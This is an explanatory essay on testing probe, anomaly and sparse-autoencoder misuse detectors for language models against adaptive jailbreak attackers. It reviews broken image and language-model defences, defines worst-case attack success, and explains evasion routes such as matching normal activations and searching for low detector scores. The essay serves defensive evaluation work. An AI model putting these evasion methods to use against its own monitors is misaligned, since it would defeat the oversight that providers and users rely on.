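# Testing misuse detectors that read a language model's internal states against adaptive attackers

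## How internal-state detectors work and what a robustness test must show

An internal-state detector is a classifier that flags misuse of a large language model by reading the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Ordinary safety filters read only the text. Developers add both kinds of safeguard because users find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. When a detector flags a request, the provider can block the answer, send the exchange to a slower and more accurate classifier, or keep it for human review.

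An internal-state detector's performance is hard to judge because the detector may catch nearly every jailbreak in a test collection but miss many that are designed to evade it. A robustness test tries to measure how far performance falls against such jailbreaks. Understanding the result requires some vocabulary from machine learning and a precise definition of what the test estimates.

### Activations and the detectors built on them

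A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is often several thousand numbers long. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, so a prompt of *n* tokens produces *n* points at each layer. Many researchers believe that concepts correspond to directions in this space. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers discuss it in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. If harmfulness has such a direction, a detector only needs to measure how far the activations extend along it.

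A probe makes this measurement. It is a small supervised classifier, often a single linear function, that learns from activations labelled harmful or benign. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained theirs on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. In the simplest version the probe averages the activations over all tokens and computes

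$$s(x)=\sigma\!\left(w\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_j+b\right)$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of token *j*, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until harmful prompts score near 1 and benign prompts near 0.

A known weakness of averaging is that a short dangerous passage in a long prompt may barely change the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore also scored each token separately, smoothed the scores with a moving average and kept the highest value. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead read only the last token of the user's message, by which point the model has processed the whole request. These methods all use linear probes, but they can give the same prompt different scores.

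An anomaly detector needs no harmful examples. Its designer collects activations from normal inputs, computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together), and scores a new activation $h$ by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by its normal spread. Suppose two activation values vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 10. A departure of 5 units gives a distance of 5 in the first value but only 0.5 in the second. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied this formula to a vector of probe outputs from every layer, fitting it without anomalous examples. The method predates its use on jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield*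 (2026) traces one line of this work to Lee and colleagues, who combined distances from several layers to detect adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. Some newer versions also use harmful examples. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits one distribution to benign activations and another to malicious ones. It first compresses the activations to fewer dimensions and then regularises the covariance, because a large covariance matrix estimated from limited data is numerically unstable.

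An anomaly detector could in principle catch a type of attack that nobody has seen. But it may also flag a harmless prompt in a rare dialect, which can lie far from the mean, and miss a plainly worded harmful prompt that lies close to it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did not study misuse, but their experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* give some idea of how reliable such detectors might be. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another, then fitted detectors to easy examples of the correct behaviour. One of their better methods, a relative of the Mahalanobis distance that also used unlabelled test prompts, averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. No detector was effective across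 all models and tasks. In a separate comparison on Mistral, widening the set of names improved detection on only one task and often made it much worse, apparently because the earlier detectors had been responding in part to an unfamiliar name.

A third design inserts a translation step. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input:

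$$z=\mathrm{act}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned, and $\mathrm{act}$ sets most entries to zero. The autoencoder that Fomin used for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, so a person can see why a classifier built on the features flagged a prompt. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which ranks features by a difference in means, keeps the top ones and trains a linear classifier on them. In another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers tested such classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts about bioweapons to see whether the classifiers would beat ordinary probes or at least be easier to interpret.

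Fomin's sparse-autoencoder classifier performed worse than the probe on raw activations, scoring 0.838 against 0.912 on prompts from datasets absent from training, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Its features were interpretable, but across the models Fomin studied, between 28% and 44% of the most important ones were shortcuts, whose usefulness depended on particular datasets being in the training mix.

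Much of the interest in probes comes from how little computation they need. A probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed, while a separate language model acting as a filter has to process the whole text again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, to screen inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds roughly 25% to running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377 thousand arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. It also describes a production-grade system at Anthropic that uses a probe as its first stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes in its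 Gemini models.

### From a score to a decision

Each of these detectors gives an input $x$ a score $s(x)$, which may be a probability or a distance. The provider picks a threshold $t$ and flags the input when $s(x)>t$. The threshold determines how many harmful inputs the detector catches and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. Ten invented prompts, five harmful and five harmless, show the trade-off.

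| Prompt | True label | Score | Flagged at t = 0.80 | Flagged at t = 0.60 | Flagged at t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | harmful | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | harmful | 0.84 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | benign | 0.72 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | harmful | 0.66 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | benign | 0.45 | no | no | yes |
| 7 | harmful | 0.38 | no | no | yes |
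| 8 | benign | 0.30 | no | no | no |
| 9 | benign | 0.15 | no | no | no |
| 10 | benign | 0.08 | no | no | no |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. At a threshold of 0.60, the detector flags four of the five harmful prompts and one of the five benign ones, so recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 60%. Lowering it to 0.35 raises recall to 100% but also raises the false-positive rate to 40%. An operating point is a threshold together with the recall and false-positive rate it gives.

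AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all the operating points in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen benign one. The table contains 25 such pairs, and the harmful prompt has the higher score in 22 of them. In the other three, harmful prompt 5 scores below benign prompt 4, and harmful prompt 7 scores below benign prompts 4 and 6. The AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

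That AUROC can be misleading. A service with millions of ordinary users cannot flag a fifth of its harmless traffic, so only thresholds that produce very few false alarms matter in practice, and these cover a small part of the area that AUROC measures. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues judged ordinary AUROC unreliable for this purpose and used a version that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary supervised probe on jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automated search that rewrites a prompt until the model complies. The probe's AUROC was 0.87, almost the same as in the ten-prompt example, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it missed 75% of the harmful responses.

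An evaluator normally sets the threshold $t$ using a calibration set of benign inputs. For a target false-positive rate of 1%, $t$ is the score that 99% of those inputs fall below. Aremu and colleagues set the threshold of their own keyed detector this way before running any attack and did not change it afterwards. A tester who adjusts the threshold after seeing the attacks can end up reporting recall at one threshold and the false-positive rate at another.

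### Average performance and the worst case

Recall on a fixed collection of jailbreaks is an average that estimates how often the detector would flag a harmful prompt drawn at random from the same source. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate it well. Even without an attacker, the estimate may not hold for prompts from other sources. Fomin assembled 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B activations. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. Part of the reason is that activations also reveal where a prompt came from, and a separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. Some datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so the probe could use the source as a clue to the label.

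Attackers create a different problem because they do not choose prompts at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Such a system may be safe enough against accidental errors, but an attacker who can search for the fault needs to find it only once and can then use it again.

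Evaluators distinguish two types of attack. A static attack, such as a stored collection of last year's jailbreaks, is fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defence. Aremu and colleagues use a narrower, checkable definition, under which an attack is adaptive if, in constructing it, the attacker queries some instance of the detector, not necessarily the deployed one, and uses the score or decision it returns. In their test of the ordinary probe, the attacker trained a separate probe and rewarded AutoDAN for prompts that evaded it. The share of harmful responses that escaped the probe under test then rose from 75% to 93%.

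Even a small search for evasions can lower a probe's detection rate. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack that followed either of two prescribed evasion patterns. When the search compared 21 variants and kept the one with the lowest probe score, the probe caught 65%, and the attack still succeeded 30% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to break 12 other recent language-model defences. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

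The quantity of interest, then, is the performance of the best attack that an allowed attacker could find. Let $Q$ be a set of harmful requests and $A$ the set of attacks that the threat model permits, the threat model being a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted actions. Attack $a$ turns request $q$ into an input $a(q)$. Let $H(a(q))$ be 1 if the model's response gives the harmful help and 0 if it does not. For a detector with threshold $t$, the worst-case success rate is

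$$W(t)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\;\max_{a\in A}\;H(a(q))\cdot\mathbf{1}\{s(a(q))\le t\}$$

The last factor is 1 when the detector does not flag the attempt and 0 when it does. If the detector also reads the response, $s$ is the score of the whole exchange. The product measures joint success, which requires the attempt to both obtain harmful help and escape the detector. A prompt so garbled that the detector misses it but the model gives a useless answer counts as a failure, as does a prompt that extracts dangerous instructions but is flagged.

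The maximum is inside the average because this attacker may pick a different attack for each request. Moving it outside gives the success rate of the best single attack across all requests. This is closer to measuring a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. That rate cannot exceed $W(t)$, because an attacker who may pick a different attack for each request can also use the same one every time.

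The threshold has to stay fixed because a detector that flags everything is useless, even though its worst-case attack success rate is zero. For example, in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, one attack placed a harmless opening before the harmful content, and the Llama probe stopped it every time. But the probe also stopped every benign input in the comparison, so it was reacting to the opening rather than detecting an attack. A value of $W(t)$ therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same $t$.

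Nobody can compute $W(t)$ directly for a realistic model, because the permitted attacks include far too many possible texts to try. Suppose an evaluator tries three attacks, which succeed on 0, 2 and 11 of 100 requests. The worst-case rate on those requests is then at least 11%, because the maximum over all permitted attacks cannot be smaller than the result of any one of them. It could still be 90% if an attack the evaluator did not think of succeeds that often. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make this argument for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Any particular attack gives a lower bound on the true adversarial risk, and they call the gap between the true risk and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to that attack. High obscurity means that the model has many weaknesses the attack fails to find.

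The measured success rate is a lower bound only if the evaluator counts successes correctly. An automated grader that mistakes vague answers for harmful ones will inflate the rate, and so will counting attacks that break the rules of the threat model. A small sample of requests adds statistical error in either direction. Correcting these errors doesn't close the gap that Uesato and colleagues describe, which comes from attacks that nobody ran.

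One verified joint success therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak, and we cannot tell which from the success rate alone. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no permitted attack works. A mathematical proof can sometimes show this by putting an upper bound on an attacker's success, and researchers have obtained such proofs for image classifiers facing small changes to specific images. Free rewording of a prompt is much harder to limit in this way, so evidence about language-model detectors comes almost entirely from attacks. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if it would probably have succeeded against a weak detector.

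## What broken defences against adversarial images taught evaluators

Most of what evaluators know about adaptive attacks comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier mislabels after someone has altered it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers usually cap the alteration, often letting each pixel value change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. To find the alteration, an attacker with access to the network computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then changes the image in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the error.

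Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published many defences against adversarial images. In four re-tests, other researchers broke nearly all the defences they examined. Nicholas Carlini took part in all four. Several of the broken defences read the classifier's hidden layers, so their failures are directly relevant to probes and anomaly detectors.

### Ten detectors that had faced only weak attacks

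By 2017 nobody had found a way to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers, mostly on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They considered three attackers. The first does not know that a detector exists, the second knows everything about it, including its learned weights, and the third knows its design but has to train a substitute copy.

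Metzen and colleagues attached a small detection network to the hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, an early design similar to a probe. It caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two quick, simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then ran a stronger attack that still targeted only the classifier. The best copy of the detector they could train caught 81% of these examples but also flagged 28% of ordinary images. When they aimed the attack at both the classifier and the detector, it defeated the detector completely. The changes to the images had to be 34% larger on average but were still invisible.

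Another of the ten, an anomaly detector, measured how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer were to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it, because the adversarial example scored as more normal than the original photograph 80% of the time. On MNIST it worked against such an attacker. An attacker who included the detector's score in the search could still evade it, but only with alterations nearly twice as large, which people could begin to notice.

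A third design relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the border of the image. The outer pixels of MNIST images are almost always zero, and the usual attacks changed them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Fomin's probes had a similar weakness when they used a prompt's source dataset as a clue to its label.

The most durable detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which its answers varied. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first adaptive attack. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, they would have reported a partly successful defence. Instead they looked for the reason, found that their attack was optimising a badly scaled quantity, and replaced it. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed alterations about five times larger, though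 still imperceptible, and they considered this the only defence of the ten they had not completely broken.

### Defences that hid the gradient

After 2017 more defenders tested against strong gradient-based attacks, and some of their defences appeared to hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and found that seven depended on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or numerically useless. Attacks that rely on these gradients fail, but adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradient another way. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

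One of these defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The strongest attack its designers tried left the classifier 32.8% accurate. They had dismissed as computationally impossible an attack that averaged over many more of the random choices, but Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence re-encoded the pixel values in discrete steps. Its reported accuracy under attack was 80% when combined with adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. The re-test reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the re-test did not invalidate its designers' claims.

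The case closest to misuse detection involved local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). This method measures how an input's activations are positioned relative to their nearest neighbours at each layer, and a simple classifier uses the measurements to detect adversarial examples. Its designers did not intend it as a defence, but they did try an adaptive attack, which never succeeded. The nearest neighbours change as the image changes, so steps towards the current neighbours often don't help the attack. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the image classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The image classifier's accuracy dropped to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The designers' adaptive attack was therefore weaker than one that ignored the detector.

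### AmI, a detector built on interpretable neurons

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced AmI, a detector for face-recognition systems. They reasoned that a network normally recognises a face by features people can also see, such as the eyes and nose, whereas an adversarial example works through neurons that don't correspond to such features. If so, a detector could check which kind of neuron a decision depends on. Some developers have similar hopes for sparse autoencoders.

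AmI first looks for "witness" neurons, which each track one facial feature. To find the witnesses for the nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which neurons changed most. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed least. Neurons in both groups counted as witnesses. With ten training images, they found fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in each layer, although the layers contain 64 to 4,096 neurons.

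AmI then runs a second copy of the network in which it weakens the other neurons and strengthens the witnesses. It replaces a witness value $v$ by

$$v' = 1.15\,v + \left(1-e^{-(v-v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the minimum value, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witness values in the layer, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the boost grows. The default $\beta$ is 60, and a smaller value gives a stronger boost. If the original network and the altered copy name different people, AmI rejects the image.

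Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven existing kinds of attack, with 100 examples for each attack setting. AmI detected 94% of the adversarial images on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs, while an earlier detector caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.32%. These results are good, but they cover only static attacks, which were not adapted to evade AmI.

A few months later, Carlini (2019) broke AmI in a short note titled *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* For each image, Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, used only the original network to make a version that it confidently assigned to that person, and checked whether the altered copy of the network gave the same answer. If it did not, he tried again. This eventually succeeded for every image, with a median of 25 attempts, so AmI detected none of the final images while still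 flagging 9.9% of harmless ones. No pixel changed by more than 0.01, about a third of the usual cap. Carlini had to ask the designers for that limit because their paper stated no threat model.

AmI caught 94% of attacks in one test and none in another, and much of the gap may come from what each test counted. Tao and colleagues counted single attempts, whereas Carlini counted whether a persistent attacker eventually got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts to get through would imply a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would have stopped roughly 97% of individual attempts, close to the original 94%. At a detection rate of 94%, an attacker with 25 independent tries would succeed about 79% of the time.

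Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence, and the search for each image did ignore the detector. But the attacker needed the detector's verdict, or a copy of the detector, to know when to stop. This feedback makes the whole procedure adaptive under the definition that Aremu and colleagues use, though the adaptation is very simple. Carlini expected that an attack aimed at AmI would need far fewer attempts.

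Ma, Ye and Mehnaz later defended AmI in part in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023). They generated 6,705 adversarial examples with Carlini's code and confirmed that the attack always succeeds at the default setting. When they lowered $\beta$ from 60 to 5, AmI caught all the examples it had missed. They concluded that AmI depends heavily on $\beta$ and that Carlini's evaluation was flawed, partly because it considered only images that had fooled both networks.

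This defence of AmI is weak. An attacker can discard the failures and use an image that works, so the successful images are the right ones to count. The examples had also passed a detector with $\beta=60$, which made them a static attack on the version with $\beta=5$. A fair test would repeat the search against the new version, but Ma and colleagues report no such attack and give no false-positive rate for the new setting. In three of the examples they print, the altered copy of the network named a third person, who was neither the real person nor the one the original network had named. A copy that had become bad at recognising faces would produce the same disagreement, and AmI would then reject ordinary photographs too.

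The reproduction by Ma and colleagues also weakens the original result. At the default setting, they detected 19% and 40% of the examples in two attacks for which the published rates were 97% and 98%. They matched the published figures for the six attack settings they tried only by choosing $\beta$ separately for each, with values from 8 to 19. A deployed detector has to use one setting against whatever attack arrives. Results also varied with the operating system and the software library. The interpretability of the witness neurons made AmI's approach plausible, but an attacker could still find images on which both networks made the same mistake.

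### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Evaluation practice had improved by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to nearly all. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and they circumvented every one. Some of their CIFAR-10 results appear below, where accuracy means the share of images that a system still handles correctly under attack.

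| Defence | Original evaluation | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuous activation function, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| Error-correcting codes across several networks | 57% accuracy | under 5% accuracy |
| Ensemble of deliberately diverse networks | 48.4% accuracy | 0% accuracy |
| Averaging over blends with other images | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% accuracy |
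| Detector based on sensitivity to noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Adversarially trained detectors added to a classifier | 30% accuracy at 5% false positives | 11% accuracy at 5% false positives |

The falls vary a good deal. Tramèr and colleagues argued that the original adaptive tests had been inadequate, but did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had stopped their attacks too early. The attacks on the diverse ensemble, for instance, had run for only ten steps. Larger steps alone cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and adding more steps cut it to 10%.

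The adversarially trained detectors are a subtler case, because Tramèr and colleagues initially thought the designers had done everything right. The system had one detector for each class and consulted only the detector for the class that the classifier chose. The original attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, which wasted effort on those that would not be consulted. Attacking only the relevant detector produced the fall from 30% to 11%.

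The noise-based detector looked for an unusual reaction to random noise, which was a property of the standard attacks rather than of adversarial examples in general. Those attacks tend to produce images that the classifier is either extremely sure or barely sure about. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until the network's final scores resembled those for the ordinary one. The detector then caught at most 17% of the examples, and none after they also allowed for the noise. They completely defeated another system by using the same approach at a hidden layer. Any detector that reads internal values has this weakness, because if an attacker can make an input's activations match those of a normal input, every statistic computed from them will also look normal.

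Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of attacks can show whether a defence is robust. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, then the leading automated test suite, had been run on four of the defences they studied. It only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely.

### From recurring mistakes to general advice

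These re-tests produced practical advice. Carlini and Wagner had asked defenders to use the strongest known attacks, show that an attacker with full knowledge fails, test on more than one dataset and release their code. They also asked for the recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, because accuracy alone can hide many false alarms. Athalye and colleagues added that a defender should state a realistic threat model and make a specific claim that others can test. They also advised running the adaptive attack after the defence is final. Any later change to the defence needs a new attack, just as a changed model needs fresh test data.

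*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* draws on such experience to provide a checklist of common evaluation flaws. Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and they warn that following the list without thinking about the particular defence is likely to be counterproductive. They also planned to revise it as new mistakes came to light. The thirteen defences of 2020 suggest that a defender could complete every item and still miss the weakness that matters, so the checklist is more useful for finding faults in an evaluation than for showing that it has none. Shared code also saves evaluators time. Carlini and colleagues note that rebuilding the defences for the ICLR 2018 re-test took five times as long as attacking them.

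Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offered a different kind of check that needs no attack. Many researchers had assumed that detecting an altered image is easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr proved that the two problems are almost equivalent, apart from the computation required.

The proof concerns a classifier that can either label an image or reject it. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The proof converts this system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. If the original system labels an altered image $\hat{x}$, the new classifier uses that label. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$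 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and uses the system's label for that image.

The search always finds something, because the unaltered image $x$ is itself within range and the system accepts it. Whatever image $x'$ it finds also has the right label, because

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

and the system never mislabels an image that close to $x$. The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

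Suppose someone reports a detector for CIFAR-10 with 90% robust accuracy when each pixel may change by up to 8/255. The theorem implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known figure when Tramèr wrote was about 79%, so the reported result would imply a breakthrough in a much-studied problem. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way. Twelve implied classifiers far better than any then known, and re-tests had already broken many of those twelve.

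A surprising detection claim could still be true despite this proof, because the search in the proof may take an impossible amount of computation, which would make the implied classifier useless in practice. Tramèr replies that nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness. The evidence suggested that the main obstacle was a shortage of training data, and the construction needs no additional data.

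The calculation does not carry over directly to prompts. The theorem works for any measure of distance, but it assumes that nearby inputs share a correct label. Changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, and a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. Asking what else would follow from a claim is still useful. A probe that caught every possible rewording of a dangerous request, with few false alarms, would come close to solving the problem of recognising harmful intent in that domain, so anyone who reports one should expect readers to suspect first that the attack used to test it was too weak.

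### The same pattern in language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that evaluation of language-model defences was worse in 2025 than evaluation of image defences had been a decade earlier. Defenders mostly reused fixed collections of old attack prompts or ran general-purpose attacks without adapting them. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, which used special instructions, additional training, separate filters or secret test prompts. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads, such as an email, to turn the model against its user.

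Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. The first follows gradients, as image attacks do. The second trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. The third has a language model propose changes to a pool of prompts and keeps the most promising ones. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For the automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues chose the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence and gave it ample computing power.

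Two defences that rely on special instructions had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed test set, but the automated search raised this to over 95%. Against a model with additional safety training, it raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. The four filters are the nearest equivalent to misuse detectors. When the search had access to a filter's confidence score and decision, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Against a defence with a secret test prompt, attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked.

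Nasr and colleagues caution that these figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure and those procedures differ. Rates of 71% against one defence and 98% against another therefore do not show which defence is stronger. The figures are also only indirect evidence about internal-state detectors, because three of the four filters are small classifiers that read text and the design of the fourth is not public.

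### Where the analogy with images breaks down

Image researchers could measure how hard a defence was to beat by the size of the alteration an attack needed. They could fix a cap and compare success rates, or let the attack run and measure how large the alteration had to be. Using this measure, Carlini and Wagner could tell that one detector made attacks five times harder while others made little difference. A jailbreak has no such limit, because it doesn't have to resemble an earlier prompt. It can be long, written in another language or spread over several messages. The attacker therefore has more freedom, and the evaluator has to measure difficulty in some other way, such as by the number of attempts.

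Automated attacks on text are also much less reliable than attacks on images. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so a gradient usually points to a slightly better image. A prompt consists of separate tokens, and a small change in wording can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues give the example of GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, which makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. They consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work with the text directly. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

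People are unusually good at attacking language models. With images, simple algorithms find adversarial examples far more effectively than any person could. Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human attackers on a subset of their text cases. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since it pools many people's attempts. Even so, an evaluation that used only the automated search would have missed almost a third of the successes. Nasr and colleagues liken this to ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks for a specific target and use automated tools mainly as help.

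Scoring is also harder, because someone has to judge whether a language model's answer contains real harmful help, whereas an image classifier's label is either right or wrong. Evaluators often give this job to another model, which an attack can also fool. An automated search rewarded by such a grader may end up producing answers that only look harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

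Attackers have less freedom with text than with images, which might help the defender. The image attacks that matched a normal input's activations could adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts. Someone attacking a probe through text can choose only among tokens, and the prompt must still convey the harmful request well enough for the model to answer it. These constraints could leave the attacker with no prompt that both gets an answer and produces normal-looking activations. Results from images can't settle whether this happens, but the adaptive attacker in the test by Aremu and colleagues evaded a probe more often without needing to control the activations precisely.

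## Stating who the attacker is and what the attacker knows

The threat model defines the set of harmful requests $Q$ and the set of permitted attacks $A$, on which the worst-case success rate $W(t)$ depends. If the threat model is vague, a provider can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a tester can claim to have broken a defence by doing something no real attacker could do. A threat model for a language model detector has many details to specify. For example, an attacker may have the model's weights but not the detector's, or may see that the service refused without learning why.

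### Goal, knowledge, feedback and permitted actions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "misuse enablement" to mean deliberately getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on it. This goal is too broad for a test, since it covers both someone who wants one forbidden answer and someone who wants help throughout a weapons project. The person who wants one answer needs only a single joint success. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which suit projects that need many exchanges with the model. To test for a universal jailbreak, an evaluator has to fix one method and try it on requests that weren't used to develop it.

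The attacker's stated goal should also include a domain. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, because companies had concentrated their protection on a few subjects. A system said to "resist jailbreaks" might therefore resist them in biology but in few other subjects.

At least four kinds of knowledge can help an attacker. Someone with the model's weights can compute the activations for any prompt on a private computer, and someone who also has the detector's weights can compute its score. An attacker who knows the threshold can tell when a prompt will evade the detector, whereas one who doesn't has to push the score lower than necessary and may spoil the model's answer. With the training data, or a similar collection, the attacker can train a substitute detector. Vassilev and colleagues point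 out that some attacks developed on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also work on closed ones, so keeping the model's weights private gives only partial protection.

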